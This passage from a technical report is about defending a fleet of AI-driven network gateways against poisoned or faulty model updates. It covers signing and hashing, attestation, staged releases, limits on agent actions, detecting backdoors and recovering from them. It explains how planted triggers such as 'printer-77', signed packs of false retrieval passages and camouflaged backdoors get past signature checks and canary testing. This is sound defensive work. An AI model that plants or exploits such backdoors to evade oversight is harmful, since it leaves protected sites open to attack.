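Signing a model takes almost no time once its hash is ready, but computing the hash requires reading the whole file. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing an 8.6 GB model with 1.6 billion parameters took up to 26 seconds on a powerful workstation's CPU. At that speed, the gateways' 4 GB model would take about 12 seconds and a 100 GB model about five minutes, in line with the estimate of several minutes in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025).

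Sentry speeds this up by hashing on a graphics processor. It divides the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many of them at once. It then builds a Merkle tree by repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. A 4 GB model has about 488,000 blocks and 19 levels of pairs, so after a change to one block, a system that has kept the tree can update the final hash with only 20 new hashes.

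Sentry's fastest method was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the main processor. The gain was largest with SHA-3, a hash function that the processor had to compute without special instructions. With the more common SHA-256, it was at most 30-fold on the same graphics card. Sentry also requires an NVIDIA graphics processor, which many gateways won't have. A gateway that installs one model a week can easily wait 12 seconds.

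The stronger reason to use Sentry is that it checks the copy in the graphics processor's memory. If a gateway verifies a file on disk and loads it a minute later, malware on the gateway can change the file in between. Checking the loaded copy detects such a change, but not changes made after the check.

#### Adapters and their base models

An adapter comes in its own file, often with its own signature. If an attacker pairs a genuine adapter with a different genuine base model, every signature is valid, but the company has never tested that combination. Spoczynski and Melara therefore argue that verification has to bind the adapter to its base model. The simplest way is to put the base model's hash in the adapter's signed description and have the gateway refuse any other base.

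#### Files that can run code

A model file in Python's pickle format can contain instructions that run as soon as software opens it, so a malicious model can take over the gateway before it classifies any connections. Scanning is not a reliable defence. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) cites research in which malicious pickle files evaded the scanners of public model libraries.

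A format such as safetensors, which stores only numbers and a short description of them, removes this risk. The gateway should still check the signature before it opens the file, because the software that reads the format may have flaws. The format also doesn't change how the weights make the model behave.

#### Who signed a model, and how it was trained

Sigstore is a signing service that spares publishers from guarding a long-lived private key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes, and signs the file's hash. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. An attacker who takes over the account can still sign a malicious model, but the publisher can watch the log for signatures it did not make. The Open Source Security Foundation's Model Signing project applies such signatures to models.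 A model often consists of many files, so the signature covers a list of the files' hashes.

A publisher's signature does not show which library a file came from, and this has caused trouble with ordinary software packages. In 2021 Alex Birsan got into the systems of Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations by publishing packages with the same names as their private ones, which their tools downloaded by mistake. McCann proposes that each library add its own signature to the publisher's, and that customers' tools reject a package from the wrong library. The central service could use this scheme when it downloads a base model.

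*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) starts earlier, by recording how a model was made. Each training step runs in a trusted execution environment, the same kind of protected hardware that can combine the gateways' model changes. When a step ends, Atlas hashes all its inputs and outputs and signs a record with a key from the hardware. Each record includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder a step without breaking the chain. The records are stored in a public log.

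| | Sigstore-based signing | Sentry | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | Who signed the model, and that it has not changed since | The same, for the copy in the graphics processor's memory | Which data, settings and software went into each step |
| Measured cost | Up to 26 seconds to hash 1.6 billion parameters | 11 to 269 times faster hashing, and about 9 milliseconds to sign | Less than 8% longer training |
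| Main limit | A stolen account can sign | Works only on NVIDIA graphics processors | Support for graphics processors is incomplete |

The overheads are not directly comparable, because the company incurs Atlas's once per training run, while every gateway has to hash the model. The Atlas figure also comes from preliminary tests on small language models. Spoczynski and colleagues halved verification time in some cases by recording which parts had already passed, but they measured this against their own slower version, not Sigstore.

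Atlas records poisoned data as accurately as clean data. Like the company's own lineage records, it helps only after someone has discovered the poisoned data, but its records are much harder to falsify.

### Proof that the device itself is unaltered

All these checks run on the gateway, so an attacker who controls it can skip them and report that they succeeded. Device attestation gives the central service evidence that does not depend on what the gateway reports.

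It relies on a security chip with a private key that software cannot read. As the gateway starts, each program measures the next one before running it. The chip keeps a running value R, which it updates for each program by

R(new) = hash(R(old), hash(program)).

Software can add to this value but cannot set it to a chosen number, so a modified program early in the sequence changes every later value. The central service sends the gateway a random number, and the chip signs that number together with R. The service then compares R with the value for an unmodified gateway. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an answer the chip signed before the break-in.

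Basic attestation covers only what the gateway ran at startup. If an attacker exploits a flaw in a genuine program an hour later, R stays the same. Some systems also measure every program that starts afterwards. This would probably have revealed the altered Reload.exe, but it would not reveal malicious code that exists only in the memory of a genuine program. Expected values also change with every software update, so a service that still uses the old ones will reject uncompromised gateways.

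### Eleven update packs on a Raspberry Pi

In October 2026, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested which bad updates an offline Raspberry Pi 5 would accept. The device ran a language model that answered questions from 950 stored Wikipedia passages. Each update was a pack containing passages, a search index and a signed list of file hashes.

The test compared two ways of checking a pack. The basic check accepted a signature from any key on the device's list and then compared the hashes. The full check also required an unrevoked key, a higher version number, a valid expiry date and a match with the device's embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching. The table gives the result for each pack.

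| Pack | Basic check | Full check | Why the full check rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid newer pack | Accepted | Accepted | |
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected | Version number not higher |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected | Version number not higher |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected | Past its expiry date |
| Pack for another embedding model | Accepted | Rejected | Incompatible |
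| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected | Key revoked |
| Signed with a revoked key, but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected | Signature does not match the named key |
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected | Key not on the list |
| One passage altered | Rejected | Rejected | Wrong hash |
| Index from another build | Rejected | Rejected | Wrong hash |
| Valid signature, false passages | Accepted | Accepted | |

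The basic check accepted six of the nine attack variants, and the full check accepted none. The full check took 4.55 milliseconds per pack, barely longer than the basic check's 4.53. The device needed almost 29 minutes to prepare the passages for searching, so it makes sense for the central service to build the search index and send it to the device.

The first version of the full check had a flaw. It accepted a signature that matched any key on the list, including the revoked one, and then checked whether the key named in the pack had been revoked. An attacker with the revoked key could therefore sign a pack, name the current key in it, and pass both checks. The researchers found the flaw during a review, changed the program to verify the signature only with the named key, and repeated all the tests. An owner who writes this kind of check should test it with a pack that is signed with a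 revoked key but names the current one.

The full check works only if the device's clock is reliable and an attacker cannot reset the stored version number. Without a reliable clock, the device can still refuse older packs but cannot tell when somebody is withholding newer ones.

#### A genuine signature on false information

The last pack in the table is the most important. For each of 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis wrote five short passages that repeated the question and gave a false answer. They added these 150 passages to the store and signed the new pack with the current key.

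Correct answers fell from 30 to zero. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave some other answer to one. On average, false passages filled 2.9 of the three places for retrieved text, leaving almost no room for accurate ones.

Together, the checks on the answers stopped only one of the 14 planted answers. One check withheld an answer if the retrieved text did not resemble the question closely enough, but the false passages repeated the question and easily met that threshold. Another checked whether the retrieved text supported the answer, which it did because the attackers had written it that way.

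Feretzakis and Papaspyridis did not test how few false passages would be enough, and a person reading the pack might have noticed five near-identical passages on one question. The test used general knowledge questions, but a security agent that consults threat reports works the same way, and a planted answer about a hostile domain could lead it to ignore an attack. The 15 refusals would matter too, since an agent that no longer recognises a known threat may not respond to it.

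The signature on this pack correctly showed that the holder of the key had approved the files, but the passages were false. No improvement to the signature check could have stopped the pack. A correctly signed model can likewise have hidden behaviour, so the company has to check an update's content and behaviour before signing it.

Testing a model is no use if somebody swaps the file before the engineers sign it. The testers should record the hash of the exact file they tested, and the engineers should sign only a file with that hash.

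### An installation checklist

The gateway should go through these steps in order, so that it never opens or runs a file it has not verified.

1. Get the time from a source the gateway can authenticate, and load the stored root file and version numbers.
2. Fetch any newer root files one at a time, and stop trusting keys that the company has withdrawn.
3. Check the timestamp, snapshot and targets files for enough valid signatures, expiry dates and version numbers. Verify each signature only with keys that belong to that role.
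4. Confirm that the update is meant for this gateway and fits its hardware, base model and embedding model.
5. Download the update, stop if it is longer than the targets file says, and compare the hash before unpacking or opening anything.
6. Refuse any model in a format that can run code.
7. Install the new version beside the current one, and confirm that the loaded copy is the one that passed the hash check.
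8. Run a short test on a few known attacks and a few connections that the gateway must never block.
9. Switch to the new version and save its version number in a single operation, so that a power cut cannot leave the two out of step.
10. Send the central service a signed report of the installed version, with attestation if the gateway has a security chip.

If a step fails before the switch, the gateway should keep its current version running and report which step failed. The eScan malware began by disabling the updater, so the company also needs a separate way to reach a gateway whose updater no longer works.

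## Releasing in stages and limiting what a bad model can do

An update that passes every laboratory test and carries valid signatures can still crash the gateways or hide a backdoor. The central service can reduce the damage by installing the update on a few gateways first, and by restricting agents' actions with limits that no model can override.

### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, protects computers with an agent called the Falcon sensor. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, so an error there can crash the whole computer.

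CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated the sensor before the failure. New versions of the software, including its machine-learning models, went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection content, which lists the behaviour patterns the sensor should look for, skipped these stages. CrowdStrike released such content 10 to 12 times a day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*.

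CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch that went unnoticed for almost five months:

- *28 February 2024.* A new sensor version could detect attacks that misuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition for this kind of detection content had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
- *5 March to 24 April.* CrowdStrike ran a stress test and released four pieces of content of this kind. All of them accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read the missing value.
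- *19 July, 04:09 UTC.* CrowdStrike released two more pieces, one of which looked for something specific in the 21st field. The company's automatic validator also assumed that there would be 21 values, and approved it. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.
- *05:27 UTC.* CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty content.

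In those 78 minutes the update reached about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Malay Mail's *Microsoft says CrowdStrike mayhem took out 8.5 million Windows devices* (2024) reports that the crashes grounded flights and forced broadcasters off the air. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at more than $500 million, according to Fortune (2024). The failure was an accident, and CrowdStrike's *To Our Customers and Partners* states that it was not a cyberattack.

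Withdrawing the content did not repair computers that had already crashed. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* describes a USB tool that Microsoft released for staff to restore those computers. It took until 29 July to get about 99% of the Windows sensors back online.

The sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it of a message between programs, so a trial on a few computers would probably have exposed the fault quickly. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

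CrowdStrike has since made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and now tests each field with a specific value. It also releases detection content in stages and lets customers decide when to install it. The length check prevents this fault, while releasing in stages also limits how many computers an unforeseen fault can reach. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), by July 2025 the sensor could also detect repeated crashes and automatically switch the computer to safe mode.

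A file for a machine-learning model caused a similar accident at Cloudflare, a company that filters and delivers traffic for many websites. The model estimates whether each request comes from a person or a bot, using a list of about 60 features that Cloudflare refreshed every five minutes and sent to its whole network. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the list with duplicates and pushed it above the software's limit of 200, as Cloudflare (2025) explains. At first, some of the new files were good and others bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff initially suspected an attack. Most traffic took about three hours to recover.

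### Choosing a canary group

The canary group is the small part of a fleet that receives an update first. By the same reasoning as for laboratory tests, a fault that shows on a share q of devices appears at least once among n randomly chosen ones with probability

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

For a fault that shows on 1% of devices, a canary group of 100 gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Share of devices that show the fault | 100 devices | 300 devices | 1,000 devices |
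|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| None, because the backdoor's trigger is absent | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A single crash may not mean the update is faulty, because gateways also crash for other reasons. Suppose that 0.5% of them crash on an ordinary day and that a bad update raises this to 1.5%. A group of 300 would average 1.5 crashes a day with a good update and 4.5 with a bad one. If the company stops the release at five crashes in a day, it will wrongly stop about 2% of good updates and miss more than half of the bad ones. A group of 1,000 would average five crashes a day with a good update and 15 with a bad one. Stopping at ten would catch 93% of bad updates and wrongly stop 3% of good ones.

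But an update that crashes every gateway would then disable 1,000 sites. Google's *Canarying Releases* therefore recommends releasing in several stages. The first stage is small and is meant to catch obvious problems such as crashes, while later stages are large enough to reveal smaller differences.

#### Which gateways to include

A purely random group can miss rare equipment. If only 50 of the 10,000 gateways use an old processor, a random group of 100 has a 60% chance of including none of them. The company should therefore include some gateways of every hardware model, software version and type of site.

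Microsoft advises customers to update less valuable devices first. It also offers a 48-hour delay for critical machines, and suggests testing updates earlier on a representative group of about 10% of devices. Updating critical machines last can conflict with testing on a representative group. If hospitals always update last, a fault that affects only hospital equipment will first appear when all the hospitals install the update. It would be better for the early group to include a few hospitals that have agreed to this and have staff ready to respond.

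The canary group may also include gateways that an attacker controls. If the attacker controls 100 of the 10,000 gateways, a random canary group of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. Ten false crash reports would be enough to stop a good update under the rule above. The company should limit how many reports from one customer count towards stopping a release, and have engineers investigate before it abandons an important update.

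#### How long to wait and what to measure

Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* puts the usual wait to catch severe faults at a few hours to a day. The wait should include busy periods, because some faults appear only under heavy load. A factory gateway that installs an update on Saturday may not handle normal traffic until Monday.

During the wait, the company should compare the canary group with gateways still on the old version, over the same hours. Comparing the same gateways before and after the update can confuse its effects with ordinary changes in traffic. Totals for the whole fleet can also hide a problem. In Google's example, a new version that fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of traffic raises the overall error rate by one percentage point.

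Google recommends no more than about a dozen measurements. For the gateways, the most useful are probably crashes, missing reports, response times, alerts, blocked connections and the share of harmless test attacks detected. Missing reports matter because a crashed gateway may be unable to report its crash. Either a rise or a drop in alerts should pause the release.

The company can reduce the risk further by first repeating the laboratory's case-by-case comparison on a copy of live traffic, while the old model stays in control. The table gives a possible plan for a weekly adapter after this trial.

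| Stage | Gateways | Wait before the next stage | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own test gateways | 20 | 4 hours | Any unexplained crash, or a block on an essential service |
| Canary group | 300 | 1 day | Clear increases in crashes, missing reports or blocks |
| Second group | 1,000 | 1 day | Smaller differences from gateways with the old model |
| Most of the fleet | 8,200 | 2 days | The same differences, or confirmed complaints |
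| Critical sites | 500 | | |

### What staging gains against a backdoor

A larger canary group or a longer wait will not reveal a backdoor if the attacker avoids using the trigger until the whole fleet has installed the model. Staging still makes the attacker wait, which gives the company a chance to discover the poisoned training data. In the plan above, critical sites receive the model more than four days after the first test gateways. If the attacker uses the trigger earlier, only the gateways that already have the new model are vulnerable.

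The company can extend this benefit by keeping a small, changing group of gateways on an older model. Suppose 5% of the fleet runs a model from before the poisoning, and the attacker sends attacks with the trigger to 200 random gateways. About ten of these attacks will reach gateways with the older model, which may raise an alarm while the others do not. An attack on one chosen hospital has only a 5% chance of reaching the older model. The gateways in this group lack the newest protection, so the company should send them urgent rules separately.

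### When waiting is dangerous

Waiting leaves the fleet exposed if an attack is already under way. Suppose that attackers capture five unprotected gateways an hour, and that one emergency update in 200 disables every gateway that installs it. The company has three options:

- *Wait 24 hours.* The attackers capture 120 gateways.
- *Release to everyone immediately.* The average loss from bad updates is 10,000 / 200 = 50 gateways.
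- *Test for one hour on 300 gateways.* The attackers capture five during the test. If the test catches nine in ten bad updates, those it misses cost another five gateways on average, and the test group itself loses one or two. The total is about 11.

With these numbers, the short test is better than immediate release unless the attackers capture more than about 44 gateways an hour. The calculation treats a disabled gateway as equal to a captured one, but owners may want to weight the two differently.

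Emergencies may also be becoming more common. CrowdStrike counted 1,413 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's monthly patches for October 2026, up from 415 in August.

Cloudflare's second accident happened during such an emergency. In early December 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, that let attackers run code on other people's servers. The flaw had the maximum severity rating of 10.0, according to TechInformed. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) shows that a blocking rule was in place by 2 December. On 5 December, the company began gradually releasing another change, which let its filter inspect more of each request.

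An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off through a system that changes every server within seconds. This exposed an old bug, which for about 25 minutes affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). The urgent protection was already going out in stages, and the change that skipped them was only for convenience. An emergency procedure should therefore cover only the protective change. Engineers should also test their emergency switches in advance, because Cloudflare had never used this one on that kind of rule.

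By May 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most configuration changes gradually, with automatic reversal if something went wrong. One of its systems went through more than 50 staged releases in a week, so staged updates can still be frequent. The new procedures also brought risks, and Cloudflare says that a change made as part of the same safety programme caused an outage in February 2026.

#### Fast and slow lanes

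Indicators, adapters and full models already have different schedules and also need different release stages. Microsoft tests even its daily detection updates on internal devices and early-access customers before releasing them gradually to everyone else. The gateway company could use four release lanes.

| Lane | Update | What it may change | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Software and full models | Most of the agent, except separately protected limits | Weeks of testing, then every stage |
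| Normal | Adapters | The model's verdicts | The four-day plan |
| Fast | Indicators | Blocks on listed addresses, for one day | 10 minutes on 300 gateways |
| Emergency | One rule against a current attack | Blocks on one pattern, for one day | 30 to 60 minutes on 300 gateways |

An emergency rule needs a longer test than a list of addresses because it can go wrong in more ways. Two people should approve it, and it should expire unless they renew it after fuller testing.

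Customers also differ in how much delay they can accept. Palo Alto Networks' *Best Practices for Applications and Threats Content Updates* distinguishes networks that put the latest protection first from those that cannot tolerate downtime. Cautious customers can delay changes to how the company's firewalls identify applications, but this also delays new threat protection, so the company's *Best Practices for Content Updates* advises security-first customers against it. Sending the two kinds of change separately would avoid this trade-off.

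### Limits that hold whatever the model decides

Staged release misses many faults. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the team at Waze, a navigation app, expects staged release to prevent about a quarter of incidents. The gateways therefore also need limits that still work when a bad model reaches all of them.

A design for internet-connected devices from June 2026 puts a separate program between the model and the network. Tolay (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge*, divides the work on a gateway into three parts:

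1. The model reads summaries of network traffic and produces a risk score. It cannot block anything itself.
2. A controller combines the score with the device's role, its importance, recent alerts and the owner's rules. It then chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as watching more closely, raising an alert, slowing traffic, blocking it temporarily or asking a person.
3. A small filter in the kernel applies the chosen action to later packets.

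If a camera suddenly contacts many unfamiliar addresses, the controller can slow the camera's traffic for a few minutes and send the administrator an explanation afterwards. For a hospital monitor, the controller would normally ask a person before doing anything disruptive. The first malicious packets can get through because the filter acts only after the controller has decided.

Tolay reports no measurements but proposes tests of speed, wrongful blocking and recovery, including a laboratory comparison with automatic reversal switched off. The design is therefore supported only by reasoning, and owners would have to measure how well it works on their own gateways.

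The fixed list matters most for a language-model agent, which could otherwise write any firewall command. The agent should be able to choose only an action, a target and a duration, and the controller should check all three against the limits.

A cap on each gateway, such as 20 blocked addresses an hour, stops a bad model from cutting off a whole site one address at a time, but 10,000 gateways could still each block the same prescription server. The company therefore also needs a fleet-wide cap that pauses new blocks on an address once, say, 50 gateways have blocked it within ten minutes. A real attack can also trigger this cap, so staff must be available to lift it quickly. Offline gateways cannot take part in the count and have to rely on their stored list of services they must never block.

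The model's own blocks should expire automatically, like those based on shared indicators. With ten-minute blocks and at most two renewals, a wrongly blocked service is back within half an hour. Any longer block should require a person's approval or evidence that does not come from the model.

Human approval works only for rare, drastic steps, such as isolating a factory controller. If each of the 10,000 gateways asked for approval once a day and each request took two minutes, the company would need 42 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. An attacker could add to the time pressure by flooding the reviewers with requests.

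These limits restrict harmful actions but do not help when a poisoned model fails to flag an attack, so the gateway also needs a simple rule-based detector beside the model. A rule might raise an alarm whenever one machine probes 100 ports within a minute, regardless of the model's output. A backdoor that makes the model classify any client named "printer-77" as safe has no effect on this rule, because the rule only counts ports. An attacker can stay below the threshold, but scanning all 65,535 ports of a machine at 99 a minute takes 11 hours. The rule will also flag legitimate network scanners unless the owner lists them as exceptions.

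The limits and rules should have their own signing keys and go through the slow lane. If a model update could change them, an attacker who poisoned the update could remove them. Like the installation checks, they work only on a gateway that the attacker does not control.

The owner must decide in advance what happens if the model fails to load. Cloudflare now keeps using the last good configuration where possible. If there isn't one, its systems either let traffic through with reduced protection or stop it, whichever is less harmful. A gateway could do the same while its rule-based detector keeps working. Letting traffic through suits a hospital's essential connections, but it gives attackers a reason to crash the model.

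### Running different models on different gateways

If every gateway has the same model, one fault can affect them all. Running different software can help, but it offers less protection when all versions depend on the same bad data. Cloudflare was running an old and a new version of its traffic software during its November and December accidents. In December, only the old version failed. In November, the same bad file harmed both. The new version returned errors, while the old one gave every request a bot score of zero, which made some customers' rules block legitimate visitors.

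Suppose a model has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. If all 10,000 gateways share it, the whole fleet has a 2% chance of failing. If the fleet instead runs four such models on 2,500 gateways each, and they fail independently, the chance that all four fail in the same year is about one in six million, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 7.8%. The average number of affected gateways is 200 a year in both cases, but with four models, failures are usually smaller and more frequent.

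If all four models learn from the same uploads, they are unlikely to fail independently, since poisoned records can plant the same backdoor in each. If half of the 2% risk comes from shared data, the chance that all four fail together is still about 1%. To be really varied, the models therefore need different training data or base models as well as different software.

Each model also needs its own laboratory tests, adapters and canary group. A canary group of 1,000 is 10% of the full fleet but 40% of a group of 2,500. Smaller canary groups would miss more faults. In an emergency, the company would have to test up to four updates at once.

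For a fleet of 10,000 gateways, two models are probably more practical than four. The company could run the main model on most gateways and use a second model on the rest, from a different supplier and trained on separately collected data. Where a site has two gateways, it makes sense to put a different model on each, so that the site keeps some protection if one model fails.

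## Detecting a poisoned update, recovering and reporting

A poisoned update can pass every test and reach all 10,000 gateways, so the company must also be able to detect it after deployment and undo it.

### Signs in a running fleet

Every sign of poisoning also has innocent causes. The last column of the table gives a check that can help tell them apart.

| Sign | How poison could cause it | Innocent cause | What to check |
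|---|---|---|---|
| Detections of one kind of attack fall | The model has learned to ignore that attack | Attackers have moved on, or customers have fixed the flaw | Replay recordings of the attack |
| The old and new models disagree | The new model has a backdoor | The new model has corrected an old mistake | Have an expert label the disputed cases, and look for a detail they share |
| An agent issues odd commands | A trigger or hidden instruction has set them off | An administrator has changed the rules | Repeat the input on an isolated copy, with and without the suspicious part |
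| Gateways stop updating | Malware has disabled the updater | A full disk, a wrong clock or a power cut | Call the site, and request attestation |
| One customer sends most reports of a failure | An attacker is faking reports to influence the next update | The customer has rare equipment | Reproduce the failure on a test gateway |

Detections can also fall by chance. If the fleet normally detects 400 port scans a week, the count will usually vary by about 20, the square root of 400. An alarm that goes off below 340 would rarely go off by chance. But if the company watches 200 kinds of attack this way, it should expect about one false alarm a month. Rare attacks are harder to monitor, because a kind that averages four detections a week will drop to zero by chance about once a year.

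A backdoor may not lower any detection count. If an attacker sends 200 extra attacks with the client name "printer-77" and the model ignores them, it still detects as many ordinary attacks as before. Disagreement between models is a better sign of a backdoor, which is another reason to keep a few gateways on an older model.

### Monitoring changes to the model

Signs in the fleet appear only after the update is running. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose watching the update process as well:

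- *Origin.* The company records who submitted each update, checks its signature and confirms that the training job used approved settings.
- *Size and location of the change.* It measures how far the weights have moved and whether the change is concentrated in a few places. An unusually large or concentrated change calls for investigation.
- *The model library.* It raises an alarm if anything other than the approved build system adds a model or changes a label such as "latest". An attacker who can move that label can make agents load a poisoned model the next time they restart.
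- *The running model.* It watches for debugging tools that attach to the model's process, and for changed settings that point the software to a different model file.

Each of these alarms can also be false. A large change in the weights may mean only that the model has learned to recognize a new kind of attack, and an engineer may attach a debugger to fix a fault. As in federated learning, an attacker can keep a malicious change within the normal range. Zhang and colleagues support their proposals only with argument, in a position paper, so an owner would have to measure how often the alarms are false.

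They also recommend comparing the events agents send with those the central service receives. If a gateway sent 500 alerts and the service received 430, somebody may be removing alerts on the way, although a poor connection could have the same effect.

### The order of recovery

Suppose that engineers confirm a backdoor with the trigger "printer-77" in the current model. They should take the following steps in order.

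1. *Stop releases.* Pause every stage, including automatic ones, so that no more gateways install the model. Keep the emergency lane open for rules.
2. *Freeze learning.* Stop central training and any learning on the gateways. Continue to collect uploads, but store them separately. Copy the models, logs and training data before anyone changes them.
3. *Contain the agents.* Limit the model to mild actions such as raising alerts, and send every gateway a rule that flags the trigger. Switching the agents off would leave 10,000 sites undefended.
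4. *Find the last clean version.* Test stored releases with the trigger. If every release after the first bad one is also bad, engineers can keep halving the range, and will need at most six tests to search a year of weekly releases. A clean result covers only this trigger, so the chosen version should also predate the attacker's first known access.
5. *Revoke keys.* Withdraw every key and account that the attacker may have used. This has to happen before the next step, or the attacker could sign another malicious release.
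6. *Restore.* Send the clean version to the fleet.
7. *Retrain.* Remove the poisoned data, train a new model and put it through all the usual tests and stages.
8. *Re-admit contributors.* Rebuild the captured gateways, give them new keys and examine their uploads separately for several weeks before using them in training.

Software can help decide which contributors were responsible. *UTrace* (2024) scores each one by estimating how the model would differ without its data. The scores become less reliable when clean and poisoned data get similar scores, so a good score alone is not enough to re-admit a gateway.

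### Returning to an older version

If the fleet runs version 50 and the last clean version is 40, the gateways will refuse version 40, because their rollback protection cannot distinguish a deliberate rollback by the company from one by an attacker. Turning the protection off for a day would let an attacker install any old version the company had signed.

The usual solution is to release the content of version 40 again as version 51. Engineers keep the same model file but write a new description of it, with a new version number and expiry date, and sign that description with current keys. The gateways accept it as an ordinary upgrade. The same protection then stops anyone from reinstalling versions 41 to 50.

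The company should revert only the poisoned part. If it also restored ten-week-old software, it would bring back security flaws that it has since fixed. But the old model may not work with the newer software, so the company should first run a short test on 300 gateways. If the company has changed the base model since version 40, the old adapter also needs its old base, and each gateway has to download 4 GB instead of 40 MB.

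#### Gateways that are offline or refuse the update

If 300 gateways are offline during the recovery, they keep the poisoned model until they reconnect. Each gateway should then install version 51 before it uploads anything, and the service should set aside the data that gateway recorded while offline. A gateway that went offline before version 41 does not have this backdoor but still needs the update.

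Some gateways may stay offline for months. The company can give every model a signed expiry date. After that date, the model can still raise alerts, but only the gateway's rule-based detector can block anything automatically. An attacker could exploit this by cutting the connection and waiting for the model to expire, so the rules must be good enough to protect the site by themselves. A technician can also bring an update on a USB stick, and the gateway should check it as strictly as a download.

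When a gateway is online but does not install the update, the company first needs to find out why. A full disk or a wrong clock is easy to fix, and a customer who has postponed updates may agree to install this one after a phone call. If the updater no longer works, the gateway may need a separate repair tool, as eScan's customers did. Until somebody repairs the gateway, the service should reject its uploads and the site's other equipment should ignore its commands.

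### When the poison is ten weeks old

Reverting to an earlier version fixes the model but not the training data. Suppose an attacker captured three gateways just before version 41, and the company discovers the poison after ten weekly updates. The reverted model, released as version 51, has no backdoor, but version 52 will learn it again if the next weekly training run uses the same data.

With good lineage records, the company can find and delete the records, at most 3,000, that the three gateways uploaded in those ten weeks. It must then restart training from version 40, because each later version may have built on a poisoned one. It should also check any labels that the poisoned models produced, since those labels can carry errors the attacker introduced into records from the other gateways.

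Missing some of the poison can undo this work. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* tested models that had 1% of their training data manipulated. The harm remained even after the researchers retrained without the 80% of manipulated data they knew about. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that the remaining poison plants the trigger again. If the company found only 2,400 of its 3,000 poisoned records, the other 600 would be more than twice the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in language models.

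*Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a way to trace a model's error back to the training records responsible, starting from as little as one input that the model handles wrongly. The company can then remove those records and retrain.

In the meantime, the fleet runs a model that is ten weeks out of date. Suppose customers face 1,000 ordinary attacks a week and the old model misses an additional 3% of them, or 30, compared with the poisoned model. If the backdoor hides 95% of attacks that use the trigger, reverting is better once there are more than about 32 such attacks a week. The threshold is lower if attackers save the trigger for their most valuable targets. Indicators and rules for recent attacks can partly make up for the old model's gaps.

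The company could instead keep version 50 and rely on the rule that flags "printer-77". That would preserve the ten weeks of learning, but the attacker may have planted a second trigger that nobody has found.

### Removing poison without full retraining

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen training data from a finished model with far less computation than retraining. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods on an image classifier and a small language model. Even with a complete list of the poisoned samples and up to 10% of the original training computation, no method removed every kind of poison they tried.

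Poisoning 1,250 of 50,000 training images cut an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But further training usually failed against poison that made the model misjudge particular images.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned samples move a model further than ordinary ones do, so a short correction is not enough. They also move it in a direction that clean data hardly affects, so more training on clean data does not push it back.

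The usual test of unlearning was also misleading. It checks whether the model still shows signs of having trained on the deleted samples, and most methods did well on it even though the poison still had an effect. *Position* (2026) therefore recommends using poisoning to test unlearning, because it shows whether the behaviour learned from the deleted samples is gone.

Other studies had more success against particular attacks. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* tested Selective Synaptic Dampening, a method that weakens the weights most closely tied to the bad data. It removed a simple backdoor when the researchers knew only 10% of the manipulated samples. Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But the original method was also one of the eight that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, and it did not fully work against the different attacks they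 used. *MUBox* (2025) likewise found that success varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack. A company that doesn't know exactly how the attacker poisoned its data should retrain if it can.

Removing data can activate a backdoor. The attack in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) uses some training records to plant a backdoor and others as camouflage to suppress it. The model passes its tests until somebody removes the camouflage. An attacker might arrange this by asking the company to delete the camouflage records for privacy reasons. The company should repeat its search for triggers after every removal, including any it requested itself.

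#### Rebuilding a federated model

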